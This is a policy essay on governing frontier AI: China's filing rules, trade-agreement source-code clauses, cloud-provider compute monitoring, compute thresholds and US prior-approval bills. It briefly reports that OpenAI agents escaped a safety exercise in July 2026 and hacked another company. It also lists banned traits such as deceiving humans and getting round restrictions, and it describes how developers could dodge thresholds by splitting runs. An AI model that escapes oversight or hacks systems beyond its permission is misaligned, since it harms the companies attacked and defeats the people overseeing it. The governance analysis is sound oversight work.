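China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, issued them with six other agencies. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description officials apply to practically any public chatbot.

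The algorithm filing requires fairly little. Under rules from 2022, a company submits its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a risk self-assessment within ten working days after launch. Registering the generative service itself is more demanding and must be done before launch. The 2023 Measures hardly describe this procedure, which has developed largely through practice and technical standards. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which checks the application and tests the model before the national office decides.

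The application includes a safety self-assessment, the terms of service, the rules staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A February 2024 technical standard called for at least 2,000 such questions. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Much of this concerns political content, though the standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

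China therefore has a form of prior approval for public release, but a laboratory can train a model of any size without registering it under the Measures, as long as the public cannot use it.

China's published rules do not require a company to file source code. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and must give "necessary" technical support. An official could stretch the support requirement to include source code. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security, but these logs need not record training runs. Chinese compliance advisers describe an application form that asks about the developer's computing resources. It is not known whether anyone checks the answers against a data centre's records.

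The evidence on this is thin. The CAC publishes the names of registered services, but not the applications, its tests or its reasons for turning companies down. Most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from lawyers and press interviews, much of it from 2023 and 2024. Officials may sometimes see code, because the Chinese state has many informal ways to press a domestic company.

### What the trade agreements forbid

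Foreign companies have worried for years about Chinese demands for their source code. In 2014 China's banking regulator required companies selling technology to banks to hand over source code, but it suspended the rule in 2015 after protests from abroad. Negotiators have since written clauses against such demands into several trade agreements. The table covers three of them: the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), and the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement.

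| Clause | Parties | What a government may not do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | United States, Mexico, Canada | Require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software | A regulator or court may require code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it guards against leaks |
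| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Japan, Canada, Australia, the UK and others | Require source code on the same condition, but only for mass-market software outside critical infrastructure | None specifically for investigations; the treaty's general and security exceptions apply |
| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | EU and UK | Require source code at all | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public safety of users online; general and security exceptions |

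The source code clauses in these trade agreements protect only foreign owners, so they would not stop Congress from requiring American laboratories to hand over their code. They also do not cover usage records or execution logs, and they probably do not cover model weights, because nobody wrote the weights as a program. A regulator could therefore request most of the information it might want about a company's computing without breaching the clauses.

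Supporters of the clauses fear that source code shown to a government will reach a local competitor. Critics answer that regulators increasingly need to inspect source code, and that a treaty drafted to stop industrial espionage could prevent them from examining a harmful algorithm.

The United States moved towards the critics' position in October 2023, when it withdrew its support for a ban on government demands for source code. It had been one of the ban's main advocates in the e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It also stopped supporting proposals there on the free flow of data. The US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The text negotiators published in July 2024 has no source-code clause. The withdrawal did not affect USMCA, whose clause still binds all three countries.

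### A request for training code

Suppose an OpenAI model breaks into a Canadian company's computers, and a Canadian regulator orders OpenAI to hand over the code it used to train the model. Article 19.16 of USMCA applies because an American company owns the code and Canada is a party to the agreement. The article's exception allows the order because the regulator is investigating a specific incident, provided that Canada protects the code from disclosure. Canada may not need the exception if the regulator threatens OpenAI with a fine, because the regulator has then not made the code a condition of selling anything.

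The result is less certain if Canada requires every laboratory to file its training code before launching a chatbot, because that is a condition of sale and there is no incident to investigate. Canada could call each review a specific "examination", but the exception would then allow what the clause prohibits. Canada could argue more convincingly that the clause protects only the code of the software on sale and of "products containing that software". OpenAI sells access to a model, and the model's weights do not contain the program that trained them. OpenAI would say that this reading defeats the purpose of the clause, since the training code is the more valuable secret. Only the US government could bring the case, through the treaty's procedure for disputes between states.

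An Australian regulator that made the same request of a Canadian laboratory would be bound by the CPTPP, which has no exception for investigations. The request would probably still succeed, because the CPTPP protects only the source code of mass-market software, and training code that never leaves the laboratory is hardly that. The AI Office would have more trouble getting a British company's code. Article 207 forbids demands for source code even when they are not a condition of market access, so the Office would have to show that it was protecting users' safety online or rely on the general exceptions for matters such as public security. Those justifications would be plausible if the Office were investigating a model that hacks companies, but much less so if it were checking copyright paperwork.

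None of the three clauses would apply if the AI Office asked OpenAI or Anthropic for training code, because the EU has no such agreement with the United States.

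## The case for monitoring through cloud providers

The trade clauses on source code do not cover usage records, and Lennart Heim, Janet Egan and their co-authors, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, think governments should start with those records anyway. They want cloud providers to act as go-betweens. A provider would identify its largest customers, compare what they say about their work with its own records, and tell the government about any mismatch. Officials would not have to enter a laboratory or read anyone's code.

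### Why start with the hardware

Heim and colleagues give four reasons why computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide. Owners can deny people access to their hardware, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. And a few companies own most of the hardware, so a regulator could reach most of the world's AI computing through them.

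Rented chips are also easier to control than sold ones, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip from another country or control what the buyer does with it. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers in American clouds, which they expected to lose American companies business and push China to rely on its own chips. The export rule of November 2026 goes much further than their proposal, which would have required a licence only for companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations, and only for very large amounts of computing.

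The advocates want a narrow scheme. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) would leave out consumer hardware and chips not made for AI. Heim and colleagues focus only on customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That helps with privacy, since customers this large are companies, and data-protection law mainly protects individuals.

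### Four jobs for the provider

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. They offer this as a concept for debate and say it is not ready to become law.

Security is the cloud provider's least controversial job. The provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software, runs firewalls and keeps each customer's work separate. The customer stays responsible for its own programs and staff. None of this requires the provider to look at the customer's data, and the government would learn only whether the provider met a security standard. American law already sets such standards for data centres that hold health or defence data. Heim and colleagues think a careful customer of a careful provider is safe from most opportunistic thieves, but they call current protection "almost certainly inadequate"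 against state-backed hackers. AI companies have good reason to welcome better security, because such hackers want their model weights.

For record keeping, the provider would store the identity and usage data it already collects. The government could receive anonymous totals showing how computing power is distributed across the economy, and could ask for a particular customer's overall usage. More detailed records would stay with the provider unless investigators needed them for enforcement or a court case. These records would be most useful after an accident or a crime, when officials need to connect an account to a real company and the company may have kept poor records or none.

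To verify what a developer reports, the provider has to analyze the data. Suppose a developer says it is training several small models, which it need not report, but the government suspects it is training one large one. The provider can add up the chip-hours and calculate the most computing that any single job could have used. It can narrow this down with readings from the chips, their power consumption and the traffic between machines. These measurements also give some indication of whether the developer is training a model or running one, though how reliable that indication is remains disputed. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. The provider could keep the measurements to itself and contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

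A provider cannot currently verify which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Biden's Order 14110 asked developers for their safety-test results and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Usage records could not have confirmed the results or the type of data.

The cloud provider would enforce the rules by withholding chips, or by slowing or stopping a job. It would act on an order from the regulator, or on a rule such as "no large training run without proof that the developer has notified the government", and would report the violation. Congress would first have to create this power for domestic customers. Heim and colleagues also want formal rules on when a developer loses access, and a way to appeal.

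This last job differs in kind from the other three, because a provider that waits for a permit before it switches on the chips is running a licensing system for the state. A government could adopt security standards, record keeping and verification without requiring permits, and much of the case for monitoring would still hold.

### Identifying the customer, step by step

Egan and Heim worked out one part of this, customer identification, in more detail. They borrowed the idea from banking and addressed it to the US government. It would work roughly as follows:

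1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP. It usually knows about very large orders in advance, because they go through its sales staff. For other customers it sets warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
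3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its registration papers, address, tax number and list of directors. It also collects the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing this step loses access.
4. The provider checks the answers against government registers. It asks in general terms what the computing is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
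5. The provider compares the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government and reports any match. Possible warning signs include an unclear source of money, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models needed.
6. The provider keeps watching for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but whose usage looks like training.
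7. The provider keeps a record of whom it served and whom it refused, and stops serving a customer if the government tells it to. A new unit in the Commerce Department would supervise the scheme, with fines for providers that deliberately ignore it and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

The cloud rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 included part of this approach, but it covered only foreign customers and required identity checks on all of them, however little computing power they rented.

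Some details need work. The scheme would need a time limit, because if the provider simply adds up chip-hours, a customer that rents a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 2 × 10^25 FLOP after about 19 months, even if it never trains a large model. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it, which was reasonable in 2023. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so there are probably many more customers in between. Egan and Heim also acknowledge that, with experiments included, a developer may use two to four times as much computing as its final training run needs.

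The high-risk profile is more worrying. One suggested sign of "strong links" to a country of concern is a director or senior manager who currently holds a post at a research institution there. A cautious provider might turn away a lawful company over one professor among its directors, since it would lose only one customer by refusing but might face a penalty for accepting.

Customers could also rent computing power in another country. Egan and Heim want the United States to bring its allies into a common scheme, and Heim and colleagues discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that take part. They admit that this restriction could hurt American chipmakers and works only while the United States and its partners make the best chips.

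### The threshold as a legal trigger

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a compute threshold as a legal filter and trigger. Crossing it starts a duty or creates a presumption, and the actual examination of the model comes later. The EU's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP works this way.

Training compute is a convenient basis for regulation because a developer can estimate it before starting and an outsider can check it afterwards. It is also expensive, so universities and small companies fall outside the law. And it is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its size, data and training compute increase. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until the ability seemed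 to appear at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Pistillo and colleagues think that training compute could matter in court even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a judge may ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. A company that trained a model on far more compute than anyone before it might struggle to argue that the model's new abilities surprised it. Judges may not reason this way, but the suggestion is plausible, and it gives developers a reason to keep good records whatever Congress does.

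The number of models above each threshold is rising fast. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26. These counts are certainly too low for December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts the number above 10^25.

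| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33, plus up to 22 uncertain | Count |
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast |
| 10^26 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 2 | Count, from estimates |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) | Projection |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | Over 200 (61 to 528) | Projection |

Even the counts are partly guesswork, because many developers publish too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI often estimates the missing figures from a model's test scores, but when this method was tried on models with known figures, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators with access to providers' records could be considerably more accurate.

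### Objections to thresholds

The most obvious objection is that training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute would. If that rate has held, the compute needed halves four times in three years, so a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2023 needs only about 6 × 10^24 at the end of 2026, which is below the EU's threshold.

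Advocates reply that regulators can revise the threshold, as both the AI Act and Biden's order allowed. But it is unclear whether they should lower it because training is getting cheaper or raise it because the number of models is growing. "Effective compute" would adjust FLOP for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. The better reply is that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models and spread to cheaper ones later. A high threshold would then give officials some warning, though it would not help them control the cheaper models.

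Another difficulty is that a model can improve a great deal after its main training run. Pistillo and colleagues report that extra training on a small, specialised dataset (fine-tuning), better prompts and similar methods can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. A developer can also let a model compute for longer on each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the loopholes that could arise from fine-tuning, inference, enlarging an existing model, and using one model to train another, for instance by "distillation", in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. If the law counts only the compute used in the final run, a developer could start from an existing model and stay under the threshold.

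The AI Act closes part of this gap by counting all the computing that goes into improving a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A cloud provider, though, sees only what its own customer does. Meta spent about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on Llama 3.1 405B and then published the weights. If a company downloaded them and fine-tuned the model on rented chips, the provider would see only a small job. Regulators could allow for such gains by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them, but it would then cover many more harmless models. Inference, which Egan and Heim left out of their scheme, would need its own limit, perhaps on the number of chips a customer can use at once.

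A customer could also split a large run between providers and stay under the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid notice at all of them. Their argument is convincing for a model far above the threshold, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would need only two providers to stay under a limit of 10^26. The two data centres wouldn't need a fast connection either, because the developer could train at the first for a few weeks, copy the weights and continue at the second.

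Heim and colleagues anticipate this and want providers to measure how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computation. A customer with 50,000 H100s would perform only about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three weeks at 40% utilisation, but a provider would be very unlikely to miss an order of that size. Providers could also compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies see only the names they have in common. Because American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, Egan and Heim ask for official guidance or a legal exemption.

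Small models are the hardest case for monitoring compute. MegaSyn, a drug-design program, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. The candidates included known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Specialised biology models can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in Biden's order, helps only if someone can see the data. Advocates of monitoring largely concede this and leave these models to other laws.

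Hooker (2024) questions whether risk changes at any particular level of compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points to growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops models and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the small-model cases support the paper's claim.

Advocates answer that they never meant the threshold to measure danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call it one tool among many and think it is misguided to ask whether tests of a model's abilities would be better, since regulators can use both. Tests measure risk more directly, but they are expensive, different testers get different results, and nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator that uses compute to decide which models to test can tolerate some mistakes.

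The argument that a threshold is only a first filter is stronger when crossing it requires little of the developer. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses little by filling in a form and showing some identification, but much more by having to stop work for six months. Thresholds are therefore good enough for the record keeping and identity checks that Egan and Heim propose, but a weak basis for deciding who may train a model at all.

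*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of any particular model. That would avoid many of the arguments about fine-tuning and distillation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* instead favors compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because thresholds are clear and verifiable. A cloud provider would find a compute threshold easier to apply, since it can count a customer's chip-hours but may know little about the rest of the customer's business. A government could still name the largest developers in advance and use the threshold to find newcomers.

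### Owners and competitors

The scheme is weakest at Google and Meta, which train models on their own machines. Heim and colleagues insist that such companies must not escape the rules by calling their usage "internal", but the companies would then be reporting on themselves. Egan and Heim leave in-house computing for further research and say that overseeing it would probably require new legal authority.

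Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, inspections, licences for large providers, and rules to keep a company's cloud business independent of its AI business. Their most promising remedy is probably a register of advanced chip sales. If officials know how many chips Google has bought or made, they can calculate the most computing it could have done, without having to rely on Google's own reports. The register would not show what Google used the chips for.

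Other providers compete with their customers. Anthropic rents some of its computing from Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, while Google DeepMind develops rival models. Under the scheme, Google's cloud business would ask Anthropic what a large job was for, monitor it, and decide whether it looked suspicious enough to report. Google can presumably see much of Anthropic's usage already, but it would gain a legal reason to ask questions and perhaps to cut off a competitor. Usage data alone could reveal when Anthropic was training its next model and roughly how large the run was.

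Financial ties, by contrast, give some cloud providers a reason to overlook violations. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI's success, and Amazon has one in Anthropic's. Heim and colleagues would use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships, and point out that platform owners in other industries face limits on how they may trade on their own platforms.

A regulator could also collect chip-hour data directly and decide for itself what looks suspicious. That would be fairer to a company like Anthropic and harder for a friendly provider to undermine. But the government would then hold a continuous record of every large developer's computing, which is much more than the advocates intended to give it.

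## The case for approval before AI work begins

Under the monitoring schemes that Heim, Egan and their co-authors describe, a cloud provider mostly watches and reports. A developer that has identified itself and filed its forms may train whatever it likes. Some politicians and researchers think that is too permissive for the most capable systems. They want developers to get permission before starting work and to show that the work is safe.

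### Harm that nobody can reverse

An official who refuses permission before a training run starts prevents the model from being created. Once the model is trained, its weights are a file that a thief, an employee or the developer can copy. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and no government could now retrieve every copy. If a model like that turned out to be good at designing viruses, officials could punish the developer and order cloud providers not to run it, but they could not stop people from running it on machines the officials did not know about.

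A model can also do damage before its release, while its developer is testing it or using it internally. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked another company. A rule that applied only to products on sale would have come too late to prevent this.

Supporters of prior approval also distrust voluntary promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep them. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, so even a sincere promise is hard to keep, whereas a permit rule would bind all the companies at once.

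The argument depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how well officials can recognise it. In simplified form, reviewing a training run before it starts is worthwhile if

q × p × H > D + f × (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the run would cause irreversible harm, H is the size of that harm, and q is the chance that the reviewer recognises a dangerous run. D is the loss caused by waiting, f is the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a harmless run, and B is the benefit lost when that happens.

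Suppose a dangerous run would cause $10 trillion in harm, waiting for review costs $1 billion per run, and the reviewer catches half of all dangerous runs and never refuses a harmless one. Review then pays for itself if more than one run in 5,000 is dangerous. If the reviewer also refuses a tenth of the harmless runs, each worth $20 billion, the threshold rises to about one in 1,700. These numbers are invented, but they show why supporters talk so much about extinction. When the potential harm is that large, review is worthwhile even if the chance that a run is dangerous is tiny, provided that the reviewer has some ability to tell dangerous runs from harmless ones and nobody else carries out the runs it refuses.

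Nobody has measured p. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but that estimate covers AI as a whole and is of little use to an official judging a particular application.

### Who has to prove what

A government that wants to stop a company usually has to show that the company is breaking a law or endangering somebody. Under prior approval, the developer must instead show that its work is safe enough before it can legally begin. When the evidence is thin, as it is for new AI models, the outcome largely depends on which side has to prove its case.

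There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer, which has the staff, the test results and the model, and earns the profits while other people carry much of the risk. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues that letting companies set commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He exaggerates, since most products go on sale without anybody's permission, but a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective.

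However, a drug exists before its trials begin, whereas nobody can test a model before training it. The developer could show how it will protect the weights, how smaller versions of the model behaved, when it will pause training for tests, and who can halt the run. This evidence is more about the developer's conduct than about the model. A regulator could therefore approve training in stages, for instance up to 10^25 FLOP, and require tests before the developer continues. This looks like the most workable form of prior approval, though the model might already be dangerous at the first stop.

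Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders set a much higher bar. They have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. No company could meet that standard with a good application alone, because it depends on the agreement of scientists and the public.

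### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most far-reaching American bill on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). It would permanently ban some systems, pause others, and create a licensing system to follow the pause.

The bill's permanent ban covers building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

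The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six on the list, and one is enough. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
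- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. This part of the ban appears to cover systems of any size. The drug-design program MegaSyn, for example, uses very little computing power but might well count as helping to design chemical weapons.

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would begin immediately, as Stan reports, and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written its rules. After that, a company would need the department's charter to develop or sell such systems. It would also have to submit a plan for review before developing each system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

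The department would have access to data centres and companies' digital systems. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Because officials would inspect the systems directly, this monitoring would also work at Google and Meta, which train on their own machines.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes this as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and forces it to dissolve permanently.

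Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz. Speaking for himself in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he says that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The endorsements show that some people who build these systems share the fear, but the endorsers are a self-selected group, so their support is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

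### Hawley's evaluation bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a milder bill a year earlier. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

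Developers of these systems would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever it needed on request, which could include the system's code, training data, weights, and detailed information about its architecture and training. Nobody could deploy a system without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

The programme would attack the model as a sophisticated criminal might, estimate the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control, and give the company a formal report. A company that had cooperated could release the model even if the report were alarming. The bill defines "deploy" as giving people outside the company access, so a developer could use an untested model internally. The duty to cooperate can start before deployment, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin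 a training run.

Hawley's bill would require developers to disclose their code to the government before release. That is a much lighter burden than proving safety, although the government would hold copies of the developers' most valuable files. It is unclear how much officials could learn from the code.

Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud deployments. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included a programme with the same name, in the same department, in a broader bill of her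 own, according to her office's summary.

### Inspectors in the data centre

Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed certain other laws. One would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. Others would have to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment.

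The bill covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Twenty megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. Existing sites of that size could still be used to train models during the moratorium, so the moratorium would limit the growth of computing power but not control how it was used.

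The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill ties these powers to enforcing the building freeze and checking quarterly reports on topics such as energy, water, emissions, wages and noise. It does not mention source code, execution logs or the jobs that customers run. Inspectors would still learn something about computing from the energy figures, because a site's electricity use limits how many chips it can run.

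None of the three bills has become law.

| Bill | What would have to wait | What would end the wait | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 / H.R. 10538, Sanders and Casar | Development and release of systems from 10^25 FLOP | The department's rules, then a charter and approval | Introduced 23 September 2026, not passed |
| S. 2938, Hawley | Release of systems above 10^26 FLOP | Cooperation with the testing programme | Introduced 29 September 2025, not passed |
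| S. 4214, Sanders | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | New laws that expressly lift the freeze | Introduced 25 March 2026, not passed |

Hawley's bill and the moratorium each went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they were introduced. Legisletter lists co-sponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee for Hawley's bill (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*) and none for the moratorium (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A House version of the moratorium, H.R. 9442, went to two committees in June 2026 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

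### An international version

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its members would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause begins. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance so that inspectors could monitor them. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model would make it harder to improve a large published model.

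Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP but almost five years to perform 10^24. A small unregistered cluster could therefore do ordinary research but could hardly complete a forbidden run. Someone might link many small clusters over the internet, so the draft also relies on tracking the chips.

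Inspectors could check what the registered chips were doing by visiting, installing cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and repeating parts of a declared job to see whether the results matched. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's proposal needs this ban because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits. But banning research goes well beyond controlling machines, and in the United States it would raise the question of whether the government was restraining speech.

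MIRI thinks the agreement could have worked technically if governments had adopted it at the time, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist. The agreement has no legal force anywhere.

### Definitions that may cover today's models

The most damaging criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill is that its wording would outlaw models that companies already have, as Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. In their own press release, the sponsors wrote that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list of banned traits.

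Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also bans automating research, without that qualifier. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so an engineer who misjudged a vague definition could face prison.

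The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover these models because the listed abilities are dangerous now, and that the department would supervise the removal of those abilities. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and many programs have none of the six traits. But a company could not wait for the department to remove a trait if possessing the model was already illegal. "Could lead to" is also far too loose for a criminal statute.

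Better drafting could solve much of this. Congress could define each trait by a test with a published pass mark and give companies time to comply. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building better AI systems). He hoped it would win some Republican votes. But when asked in an interview how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

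Hawley's bill avoids the problem by relying on training compute and leaving testers to assess the traits. The criticism is therefore a strong objection to one proposal but a much weaker one to prior approval in general.

### Delay, and officials who cannot judge

Any approval system causes delay, and the Sanders and Casar pause would last until a new department was ready. That wait could be long, since the Commerce Department still has not finished the cloud rule it began in 2021. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, while one that disliked the law could fill them quickly and write very loose rules.

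Supporters would answer that slowing down is the purpose, and that society can recover from a late product but not from a catastrophe. That is persuasive for the few runs that might be catastrophic, but less so for everything else above 10^25 FLOP, a level that dozens of models have reached. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when people die waiting for a treatment. A higher threshold and a deadline for decisions would reduce the harm from delay. Congress would then have to decide what happens when officials miss the deadline, and automatic approval would put the burden of proof back on the government.

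Officials may also be unable to tell a safe plan from a dangerous one. In that case, q in the formula above would be close to zero, and the review would cause delay without preventing harm. Keeping every unproven system off would be consistent, but it would turn approval into a ban. Sanders and Casar would give their department an advisory board of experts, but Hawley's order of events is more promising because officials would spend a year testing real models before recommending what a licence should require.

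Critics also doubt that AI needs its own regulator. In early September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating one and favour existing rules for each sector, according to Forkast. Those rules work reasonably well for an AI product that gives medical or financial advice, but they do little about training, because no existing US regulator has clear authority to approve a training run.

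### Development moving abroad

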